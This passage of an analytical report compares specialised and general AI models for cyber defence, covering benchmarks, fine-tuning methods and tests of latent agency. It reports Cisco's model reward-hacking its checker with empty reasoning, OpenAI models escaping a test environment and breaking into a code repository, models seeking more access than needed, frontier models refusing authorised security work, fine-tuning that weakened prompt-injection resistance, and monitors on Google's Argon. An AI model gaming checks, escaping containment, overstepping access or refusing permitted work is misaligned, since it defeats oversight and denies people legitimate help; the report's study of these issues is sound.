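Dahiya and colleagues make the broader claim that cybersecurity needs its own foundation models. All five list addresses at SuperIntel, and two of the eight models they tested are SuperIntel's.

In Dahiya and colleagues' first test, a model reads a single function in C, Java or Python, decides whether it contains a flaw, and names the type. The test data come from VulnLLM-R, a project built around a specialised reasoning model for finding vulnerabilities, but the comparison did not include that model. SuperIntel's Defense model got 87.3% of the 150 functions right. OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the best of the six frontier models, got 83.3% right, a difference of six functions.

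Four of the six frontier models found more of the flaws than the specialist, the Defense model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 72 of 78, and the Defense model found 66. The Defense model made up for this with fewer false alarms, because its developers had trained it to answer "harmless" when uncertain. Prompting a frontier model to do the same might also reduce its false alarms.

Dahiya and colleagues also left out the untuned parent model, so the comparison can't show how much their security training contributed. The Defense model has a clearer advantage in efficiency. It used 218 tokens per function on average, while the five frontier models whose reasoning they measured used between 572 and 4,360.

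The gains were much larger in their second test, in which an AI agent examined a running web application without seeing its source code. Dahiya and colleagues built five applications containing a total of 118 known flaws and compared four set-ups. The main results all come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It found 17 flaws with only a general instruction, and 36 with professional testing tools as well. It found 83 with the same tools and a written procedure for each type of flaw. The procedures made the agent cover each application systematically and compare anything suspicious with normal behaviour. In the last set-up, a fixed program confirmed the findings instead of the model, and the total was 68.

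In their summary, Dahiya and colleagues give the general agent's coverage as 4–8% with a plain instruction and 10–19% with tools, but the totals from these counts across the five applications are higher, at 14% and 31%.

The jump from 36 flaws to 83 came from the method, since the agent and its tools stayed the same. Dahiya and colleagues accept that "methodology, not scale, is the primary lever". Their finding supports giving a general model better procedures at least as much as it supports training a new model. They report that SuperIntel's models confirmed a similar number of flaws when used in place of Claude in the last set-up. That is a respectable result for models that a defender can run on a single powerful processor, but it doesn't show that they are more capable than Claude. Dahiya and colleagues had also used the same applications to generate training data, which would tend to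 help their own models.

The choice of model still mattered, because a procedure evidently works only if the model can follow it for long enough. With the same written procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 48 of the 118 flaws. In longer runs it lost track of the task and began testing parts of the application at random.

Apart from any difference in skill, specialised models had the practical advantage of refusing less often. GPT-5.4 refused authorised testing in two or three of every five runs and could not reliably complete the written procedures. Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos but repeatedly met refusals on cybersecurity grounds. A defender may choose an open-weight model because it will do the work, even if a frontier model would do it better.

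### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone and inside a larger system

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in July 2026 to find, check and patch software flaws. The *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes three stages of training. The first produced MAI-Thinking-1, a general model trained on code, academic papers, news, forums and other web content in many languages. In the second, Microsoft trained a version of that model on more code and programming tasks to make MAI-Code-1-Flash. The *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* describes MAI-Code-1-Flash as a fast assistant for everyday programming, trained directly with the harness of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

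For the security stage, Microsoft added tasks, many of them synthetic, that range from preparing and scanning a codebase to writing a patch. It also used reinforcement learning in environments where the software runs, so training could depend on whether an action worked. Microsoft chose this material because general datasets contain little of it. The training data exceed ten trillion tokens in total.

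Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as small because it uses only 5 billion weights for each token. It has 137 billion in total, divided into groups called experts, and only some experts process each token. The number of active weights largely determines how much computing each token needs, but the knowledge the model might contain depends on all of its weights and on its training data. For a defender who wants a model with limited knowledge, this one is therefore less suitable than the word "small" suggests. Microsoft did train it to forget some material unrelated to cyber defence, such as help with developing weapons.

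Microsoft tested the model alone with a simple harness. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which measures whether an agent can exploit real flaws in web applications, and 0.651 on CRSBench, which covers the whole process an automated security system carries out. On CyberSecEval4 it scored 0.553 for threat intelligence and 0.33 for malware analysis. It scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. The model card gives no scores on these tests for the coding parent or for any frontier model, so readers can't tell what the security training added.

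The zeros on ExploitGym could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it refused the tasks. Microsoft tested the released version, which it had trained to do defensive tasks and not offensive ones. The difference matters to a defender who wants a bounded system, because someone may find a way around a refusal.

Microsoft designed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for MDASH, a system in which more than 100 agents, running on several models, find, check and fix flaws. The company tested the system on CyberGym, a benchmark with more than 1,500 tasks from 188 software projects. After Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the score rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. Suleyman and Gallot report that the new combination costs half as much as Microsoft's previous best, which used three OpenAI models.

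OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still does the hardest work, so the combined score can't be credited to the security model alone. Suleyman and Gallot say that the smaller model can handle up to 90% of tasks. In Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, put its share of the work at roughly 95%. Neither percentage shows how much of the score depends on GPT-5.4, because the few tasks it receives may be the ones that separate a very good system from an adequate one. Two further runs would help a builder most, one using GPT-5.4 for everything in MDASH and one replacing the specialist with the coding parent.

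The result also depends on what counts as success. In a clarification dated 13 August 2026, Microsoft said the 96% figure counts any input that crashes the program, whichever flaw causes the crash. The score is 90.4% if at least one of the system's attempts must trigger the known flaw, and 86.3% if the system must pick a single attempt. Microsoft's chart showed four rival models scoring between 83.2% and 85.6%. If those scores came from the strictest measure, Microsoft's lead over the best rival would shrink from about ten points to less than one point.

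Saving money seems the better reason to copy this design, in which a specialist handles the routine work and an expensive general model handles the rest. Sending most tasks to a specialist doesn't limit what the whole system can do, because the hardest problems still go to a frontier model.

### Google's specialist and its general model

Google's staff have argued for both routes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, Google Cloud's deSouza recommended a strong general model with suitable tools, context and access controls, and said customers shouldn't expect a separate cyber version. Yinon Costica of Wiz, a Google-owned security company, added that defenders know more about their own organisation than attackers do, and that giving a general model this information improves its results.

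Google has nevertheless released separate versions. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) announced a light model that Google fine-tuned from Gemini 3.5 Flash to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. They compared it with its parent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and gave each model the same number of calls. The specialist found 55 confirmed flaws, including ten that both other models missed. The parent found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

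This test included the model the specialist was fine-tuned from, so it is better evidence for fine-tuning than Microsoft's combined score or SuperIntel's comparison. The specialist found 17% more flaws than that model. However, the result covers only one program, which Google maintains, and Google also sells the specialist. The comparison with Anthropic is also limited. Google left newer rival models out of a related test on changes to Chrome's code because they refused the task.

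Popa and Flynn's argument for a light model concerns search. A large program has far more paths through its code than anyone can examine, so many cheap attempts may find more than one expensive attempt. If a single call finds a particular flaw with probability p, and the calls are independent, then n calls find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If calls were independent, a model that finds a flaw 30% of the time would find it at least once in five calls about 83% of the time. Real calls to the same model are not independent, and Popa and Flynn warn that basic models can keep returning to the same flaw while missing others. For Google's own CyberGym result, its CodeMender harness could call the model up to five times to produce one report. The rivals' scores came from their developers, so the chart does not compare models under equal conditions.

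In September, Google offered a newer specialist, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to governments and selected companies through its Fairwind Program. More than 650 partners were taking part, and they had to allow only their own security staff to use the model. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) argued that defenders had faced a choice between frontier models, which could be expensive and "difficult to control", and small open-weight models, which might struggle with complex repairs. Google offered the specialist as an alternative to both.

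The published results supported the cost argument. According to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*, the specialist fixed 47.2% of the problems on CWE-Bench at the first attempt, while a leading frontier model that the article doesn't name fixed 47.8% at a much higher cost. Google's Chrome security team also found that the specialist wrote 2.6 times as many correct patches as much larger commercial models.

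Four weeks later, Google announced a general model for the same defenders. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduces it as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Members of the Fairwind Program are to receive a version without the safeguards that normally block cyber requests, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026). Google says the model can find, validate and patch critical flaws without human help.

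Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in a Wiz test that gave the models live web systems but no source code. It did better at mapping what an attacker could reach, finding flaws and producing evidence for them. It also scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, about 21 points above the specialist's earlier result if both figures come from the same version of the test. Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in widely used hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

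Fine-tuning may still help despite these results. Argon belongs to a newer generation than the specialist it beat, and the test without source code differed from the code repair that Google built the specialist for. A version of Argon fine-tuned for security might do even better. But in Wiz's test, at least, the specialist's advantage over its parent was evidently smaller than the improvement from one generation to the next. A builder who fine-tunes should keep the training data and tests so that they can repeat the work when a better parent model appears.

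Argon will initially cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices will later double. It can write up to a million tokens in one response, so the output of a single response could cost up to $10 at first and $20 later. These costs add up quickly for a defender who scans every change to a large codebase, so the lighter model may still be the better choice even though it misses more. Help Net Security also reports that Google uses monitors to watch Argon's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. The monitors are Google's response to the problem of control that Flynn had raised against frontier models.

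### Matching the starting point to the task

When two starting models perform about equally well, a defender should prefer the narrower one because it has fewer capabilities to remove or contain. Before paying for fine-tuning, the defender should try the original model with good written procedures and measure how much room for improvement remains. The recommendations below for triage and incident investigation are the least certain because none of these comparisons tested either task on its own.

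| Task | Starting point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | A narrow model trained from scratch | The labels are fixed and the data plentiful, and the builder has to retrain regularly anyway |
| Sorting documents by sensitivity | A small open-weight model, fine-tuned | The model has to read ordinary language, and the files can stay on the organisation's computers |
| Vulnerability triage | A small open-weight model, with a frontier model for reports it can't settle | The output is short but may require broad knowledge, and reports of unfixed flaws are sensitive |
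| Frequent scans of a large codebase | A light general model that its developer has fine-tuned for security | The cost of each call limits how much code the defender can cover |
| Finding flaws that other tools have missed | A frontier model with written testing procedures | The work needs long chains of reasoning, and good procedures can more than double the number of flaws found |
| Incident investigation | A frontier model, or the strongest open-weight model if the records can't leave the organisation | Labelled examples are scarce, and the explanation often depends on knowledge from outside security |

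## Fine-tuning the model for defensive work

When fine-tuning a parent model, builders mostly use continued pretraining on domain text to add to what it knows, supervised fine-tuning on examples to teach it how to do a particular job, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to make it succeed more often at something it already does some of the time. Many security models go through more than one of these stages, usually in that order.

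Cisco, a maker of network equipment, has described in unusual detail how it trained its open-weight Foundation-Sec-8B models. They start from Llama-3.1-8B-Base, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. OpenAI starts its Cyber models from frontier models and discloses much less about their training. But it released four versions between May and November 2026, so they are good evidence of how quickly a specialist model becomes outdated.

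### Continued pretraining on domain text

Continued pretraining uses the same loss as the original pretraining but trains on documents about security. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, put Cisco's collection at 8 billion tokens. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, gives about 5.1 billion and reports that Cisco crawled the web, kept the relevant pages, and then removed near-duplicates and low-quality material. Even the larger figure is less than a thousandth of the ten trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's security model, so Cisco's model depends heavily on what Llama had already learned.

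This method suits a builder whose parent model was trained on too little text about the domain, if a large body of good text exists. The amount of text may matter less than one would expect. Mayoral-Vilches cites a project that trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on only 126 million words and outscored specialised models trained on roughly twenty times as much. But that parent model was nearly nine times the size of Cisco's, so the choice of parent may explain the result as much as the choice of text.

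The retrieval that Garg described works better than continued pretraining for facts that change every week. Continued pretraining also doesn't produce a usable assistant. Foundation-Sec-8B, the model from this stage, continues a piece of text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

### Supervised fine-tuning on examples

Cisco's first assistant was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the base model to follow instructions. They avoided using it to teach new security facts because earlier studies had found that doing so makes a model more likely to state falsehoods. One plausible reason is that training on a fact the model hasn't already learned teaches it to make unsupported claims. After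 supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

One experiment probably supports this policy, although it seems to contradict it. Huang (2025), in *Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge*, trained a Llama 3 base model on 80% of the CyberMetric-10000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 37% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues measured 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose assistant, on a smaller CyberMetric set. The questions and model versions differ, and Huang interprets the gain as embedding security knowledge in the model, but Llama seems to have already had most of that knowledge and needed to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions.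 Dobrovolskyi reached a similar conclusion about document labels.

A builder should therefore choose supervised fine-tuning when the parent model knows the material but uses it in the wrong form, and when the organisation has good records of the work. If the verdicts in past triage records were careless, the model will learn to give careless verdicts.

Cisco's second assistant, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues started from the same security base model and trained it on about two million synthetic examples, which they generated with an agent running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, so this stage was partly distillation from a larger general model. Just over a quarter of the examples concerned security, about a third were mathematics and coding problems, and the rest covered instructions, conversation, science and safety.

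Weerawardhena and colleagues found that varied examples help a model retain what it already knows, which is a reason to spend most of a security model's examples on other subjects. Their assistant lost only a little of the base model's knowledge. This is a problem for a defender who wants a narrow system, because the general examples that protect the security knowledge also preserve the model's general abilities in practice.

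For multi-step work such as an investigation, a useful training example records the whole session, including failed commands. Mayoral-Vilches describes a collection of 230,935 such logs, gathered over fourteen months from users of an open-source security agent. He roughly classified 36.4% of the users' prompts as offensive and only 4.4% as defensive, so a model trained on a representative sample would learn much more about attacking than defending. Users also routinely pasted live passwords and the names of working servers into their prompts, so a builder has to remove these before training. His company, Alias Robotics, supplies the collection to partners and selected customers, and he argues that it will make private security models practical.

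Training on session records can also give a model habits that depend on one harness. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of 16 test environments in which agents trained on session records did much worse after small changes to the interface, while models without that training stayed largely stable. A defender can reduce this risk by varying the names and formats of the tools in the training examples, and by testing the finished model in a harness it has not seen.

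Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken a model's protections. In another experiment he cites, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 54,928 synthetic security examples. Its score for resisting prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the input redirect the model, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. A triage service with that weakness would be easy to mislead, because flaw reports come from strangers.

### Training a small part of the weights

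A builder can run supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without changing all of the parent's weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, and full fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA freezes a matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder chooses the rank, r, to be much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the correction. Training normally starts with B at zero, so W′ initially equals W.

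A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each contain 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the builder trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67,108,864, or 0.39% as many.

For an input x, the product Ax is a list of 16 numbers, and B turns that list into a change in the layer's output. The rank therefore limits the correction to responding to at most 16 independent features of the input. This is often enough to teach a format or a way of working. Builders more often train all the weights when they want the model to absorb billions of tokens of new text, because a low-rank correction can store less information.

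QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the frozen weights at about 4 bits each. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model then take up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes at the common 16 bits. In Huang's comparison, LoRA reached 84.0% accuracy and QLoRA 84.3%, both at rank 8, while full fine-tuning reached 76.2%. This shows that LoRA and QLoRA can work, but it isn't good evidence that they are better than full fine-tuning, because the full fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples. The test questions were also all multiple-choice and came from the same collection as the training data.

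LoRA stores the changes from fine-tuning in a small file, called an adapter, and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. An organisation can therefore keep one adapter for triage and another for malware reports, and load either onto the same model. If an adapter works badly, the operator can remove it and recover the original model exactly. But anyone else who has the files can do the same, so LoRA doesn't guarantee that an ability has been removed.

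### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In security, a program can often score the model's output for reinforcement learning. It can run tests on software the model has patched, or compare the model's classification of a flaw with the one in a public database.

Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to fine-tune the model on tasks in security, mathematics and following instructions. For each task, the model wrote five answers and a checking program marked each one right or wrong. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

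If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, the comparison teaches the model nothing. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both kinds of answer is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

This is about 94% when the model succeeds half the time, 23% when it succeeds one time in twenty, and 5% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model sometimes gets right. If it almost never succeeds, the builder needs to start with a stronger parent model, easier tasks, or some worked examples.

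Where those conditions hold, a small model can do very well on a narrow task. Mayoral-Vilches cites a model with 4 billion weights that learned to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines. Its builders trained it on 1,000 example sessions, then used reinforcement learning on machines generated for the purpose. It succeeded in 95.8% of attempts on twelve new scenarios, within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers use this skill, but defenders can also use it to check their own organisation's machines. The result also confirms that reinforcement learning can teach a small specialist to pursue a goal over many steps.

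The method's weak point is the checking program, because training favours anything that passes the check. In Cisco's first attempts, the model learned to give correct final answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. Sometimes it wrote only "No" in place of its reasoning, whatever the question. The program checked only the final answer, and the loss calculation favoured short responses.

Yang and colleagues fixed this with a penalty for reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. They value written reasoning because an analyst can inspect it before acting on the answer. The penalty ensures there is something to inspect, but it doesn't check that the answer follows from the reasoning, so a defender who wants to rely on the reasoning has to test that separately.

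Long answers caused the opposite problem. On tasks where the model was weak, it sometimes produced long stretches of gibberish. If the loss was averaged over every token in a batch, those stretches counted more than short, sensible answers and could destabilise training. Averaging the loss within each answer first gave every answer equal weight and solved the problem.

### Penalising distance from the parent

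A model that trains only for success may lose abilities that the checker never measures. Builders therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, called the reference. The objective to maximise is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β D(πθ ‖ πref).

Here x is a task, y is the model's answer, and R is the score from the checker. The model being trained gives each possible answer the probability πθ(y|x), and the reference gives it πref(y|x). The divergence D is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of

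log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x).

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model becomes more likely to give answers that the reference model would rarely give. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

For any one task, the best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

If the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal model trained with the penalty multiplies the parent's probability of each right answer by the same factor, so answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the parent solves a task in 20% of attempts, 15% with a short explanation and 5% with a long one. The ideal trained model succeeds nearly every time and still gives short explanations three times as often as long ones. Without the penalty, any mixture of the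 two would score the same, and training could drift toward either.

Cisco set β at 0.02, which leaves the model plenty of room to improve. In the example, a model that gave only right answers would diverge from its parent by log 5, or about 1.61. The penalty would be about 0.03, while the average score would rise by 0.8. A much larger β would keep the model closer to its parent, but the model would succeed somewhat less often.

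The protection is incomplete because training measures the divergence only on its own tasks. Behaviour on other tasks tends to stay similar because the same weights produce it, but the objective does not guarantee this. The choice of reference model also matters. Yang and colleagues used the model from after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty could not restore anything Llama had lost in the earlier stages.

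The penalty preserves unwanted habits as readily as useful ones, which matters to a defender concerned about latent agency. If the parent model tends to finish a job by seeking more access than it needs, and the checker passes the result, the penalty tends to keep that habit in place. To change the habit, the builder has to include it in the score.

### What Cisco's model gained and kept

Yang and colleagues tested their reasoning model on ten security benchmarks and ten general ones. The table shows some of the scores as percentages. Meta's assistant is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model as theirs but no special security training. They tested GPT-5 only on the security benchmarks.

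| Test | Meta's assistant | Foundation-Sec Instruct | Foundation-Sec Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known flaws by type | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same task with recent flaws | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Naming attack techniques in a report (F1) | 13.2 | 35.8 | 49.1 | 57.8 |
| Threat questions needing several steps | 33.5 | 36.4 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 88.8 |
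| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.8 | 66.0 | 68.3 | – |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 67.4 | 66.7 | 69.9 | – |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 84.8 | 82.3 | – |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 47.9 | 43.6 | 43.3 | – |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 82.3 | 82.3 | 79.9 | – |

The largest gains came on tasks with a fixed scheme of answers, much like the tasks in the training data. One was classifying flaws, which means reading a description and choosing a type from a standard catalogue. On this task, a model with 8 billion weights matched or slightly outperformed GPT-5. Yang and colleagues made the second version of the test from recent records to check whether the model had just memorised the answers. Its score fell about five points on the newer flaws, roughly as much as the score of Meta's assistant, so the skill appears to be real.

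That check mattered because contamination is a serious problem in this field. Weerawardhena and colleagues examined Primus-Reasoning, a public training set built partly from the CTIBench security tests. Depending on how they measured overlap, between 73% and 92% of the questions in two of those tests had a match in the training set. A model trained on it could score very well on those tests without learning much that a defender can use.

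Cisco's model scored nearly eight points higher than Meta's assistant on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, but 23 points lower than GPT-5 and slightly lower than untuned models such as Phi-4 and Qwen-3-14B. It did a little worse than Meta's assistant on SecBench and one other broad test of security knowledge. Cisco's training evidently taught particular security tasks much better than general reasoning about security, which still depended on the parent model.

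The model kept most of its general abilities. School mathematics was unchanged, varied reasoning improved by 2.5 points, and the clearest loss was 4.6 points in competition mathematics. These results partly reflect new teaching rather than retention, since most of the two million examples had nothing to do with security. Yang and colleagues present the result as a strength, which it is for an analyst who wants a versatile assistant, but a defender who wants a model with limited abilities would get a thoroughly specialised one that can still do nearly everything its general counterpart can.

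The scores are also a poor guide to some kinds of defensive work. Weerawardhena and colleagues sorted the common security tests by topic and found far too many questions about application security and too few about security operations, so a defender building a model to investigate incidents would learn little from the scores.

### What OpenAI's specialists added to their parents

The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's first specialist in this series, was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5 rather than to have more knowledge. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused legitimate work, such as testing whether an organisation's own server could be broken into. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the preview as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test, and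 recommended the general model for most defenders.

Later versions also had training to improve their skills. The table lists each release with its parent and how the two compared.

| Specialist | Announced in 2026 | Parent | Compared with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals; no large gain in skill intended |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | GPT-5.5 | CyberGym 85.6% against 81.8%; ExploitGym 39.5% against 25.95%; SEC-bench Pro 69.8% against 63.1% |
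| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better at writing exploits on ExploitGym; worse on two other tests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | Found 40.3% of the flaws in a web-testing benchmark, against 32% |

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports the June scores and says that the specialist kept GPT-5.5's general intelligence, but gives no general test results to support this. The smallest gain, 3.8 points, was in reproducing known flaws on CyberGym, and the largest, 13.55 points, was in writing exploits on ExploitGym.

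Refusals may complicate these comparisons, as with Microsoft's zeros on ExploitGym. OpenAI did not report how many of GPT-5.5's failures on ExploitGym were refusals, and one would expect the most refusals in exploit writing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares models on an internal set of advanced security requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%. Sol still completed only 2% when OpenAI switched off the filters around it. Its refusals evidently came from its own training, so OpenAI had to change the weights.

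GPT-5.6-Cyber's other results show that specialized training can make a model worse at related work. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse when asked to find flaws and write them up. OpenAI believes this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed, so the general model might be the better choice for a team that has to persuade busy programmers to fix something. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, when both models had the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600 turns.

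The next specialist was built from a much stronger model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-6 Astra to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write repairs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated them as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, and the model contributed proposed patches.

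ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 8.3 points higher than Astra in web testing. Refusals could explain part of that lead too, since Astra refused every task in another of OpenAI's tests. Based on internal tests, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays that statement from CyberScoop, a security publication.

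The training also addressed unwanted behaviour. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into a major online code repository. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of that incident, and OpenAI worked to reduce reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task intended). This is an attempt to make the training score account for unwanted habits. In OpenAI's own tests, the model almost always left an out-of-scope service alone.

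### How often to rebuild a specialist

A specialist stops being worth using when a newer general model does the job better. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%, an improvement of 16.4 points in three months. That improvement combines the effect of fine-tuning Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, with any lead Astra already had over the old specialist. If Astra's lead accounts for most of it, a defender could have upgraded to Astra and skipped the fine-tuning. Help Net Security and ETV Bharat compare the two specialists on this test but give no score for Astra, so their comparisons don't show how much each part contributed. Older scores can't fill the gap, because OpenAI moved ExploitGym to a new, more secure set-up in August. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, before the move, but did worse than its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, when OpenAI ran both on the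 new set-up.

Other tests suggest that much of the improvement comes from the new parent model. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol 34 (15%), with no special security version involved. ExploitBench allows a more direct comparison with the old specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored below Sol in August under the standard limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for Astra, so the new general model had overtaken the old specialist on that test at least.

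Astra began to reach customers in early September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber. A company that had spent a month adapting its procedures to GPT-5.6-Cyber would have had to reconsider almost as soon as it finished. The specialist version of Astra came nine weeks later. Until then, defenders had to choose between GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would do the work, and Astra, which was more capable but might refuse.

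GPT-6 Cyber's position may not last long either. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model, came out within a few weeks of GPT-6 Cyber. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-6 Astra both succeeded at a simulated break-in to a company network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model's median cost per successful run was $168, against $429 for the older one. A configuration error started both models further inside the network than intended, which made the test easier. Neither report compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Cyber, and the specialist may still be more skilled. But a general model that does similar work for two-fifths of the cost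 can displace a specialist without scoring higher.

Some kinds of specialisation keep their advantage over newer general models longer than others. Yang and colleagues compared Cisco's reasoning model, which was fine-tuned from a 2024 model, with Qwen-3-8B, a general model of the same size from 2025. Each scored higher on five of the ten security tests. Qwen-3-8B led on all four tests of broad security knowledge and very slightly on predicting severity. Cisco's model led by 21 points on classifying known flaws and by 24 points on classifying recent ones. A newer general model has more knowledge and reasons better, but its training isn't designed to teach it one organisation's labels or one catalogue's conventions.

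The rebuilding schedule should therefore depend on what the fine-tuning was for:

- A specialist that sorts reports into a fixed scheme can probably stay in service through several generations of general models, as long as its own accuracy holds up.
- For a specialist that looks for new flaws, the defender should test each major general model when it comes out. If the untuned model does better with the same tools and written procedures, the old specialist should go, and the defender can decide afterwards whether to fine-tune the replacement.

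The builder can reuse saved examples and checking programs with a new parent model, but not a LoRA correction, because training fitted it to the old model's weights. Some of the reinforcement learning tasks will also be too easy for the new model. If it already solves a task 95% of the time, only about 23% of its groups of five answers will include a wrong answer to learn from, so the builder needs harder tasks.

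Good safety test results for the old specialist are also weak grounds for trusting the new one, because the new parent model may behave differently and the same training may affect it differently. OpenAI's four versions came out about two months apart on average. A defender who keeps to that pace needs safety tests that take days. Otherwise, each specialist will be nearly due for replacement before anyone knows how it behaves.

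## Testing whether the parent's agency carries over

Safety tests for a new specialist need to measure two aspects of latent agency separately. Capacity is the ability to plan and act over many steps. Tendency is how readily a model uses that ability when nobody has asked it to. Suppose a triage service can't open the code that a flaw report refers to. With enough capacity, it could search the network for a password to get in. Its tendency determines whether it does that or returns the report with a note about the missing access.

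Testers measure capacity by giving a model a hard goal, good tools and plenty of time, then counting its successes. They measure tendency by giving it a task that includes a chance to overstep, then counting how often it does. A model that breaks into a test network on request shows only capacity. A low tendency score is harder to interpret, because the next task may offer a chance to overstep that nobody tested.

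### Capacity in the parent and the specialist

GPT-6 Astra, the parent of GPT-6 Cyber, can clearly work independently for long periods. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed a simulated break-in for the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute gave the models an objective and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run took Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous parent, failed every time.

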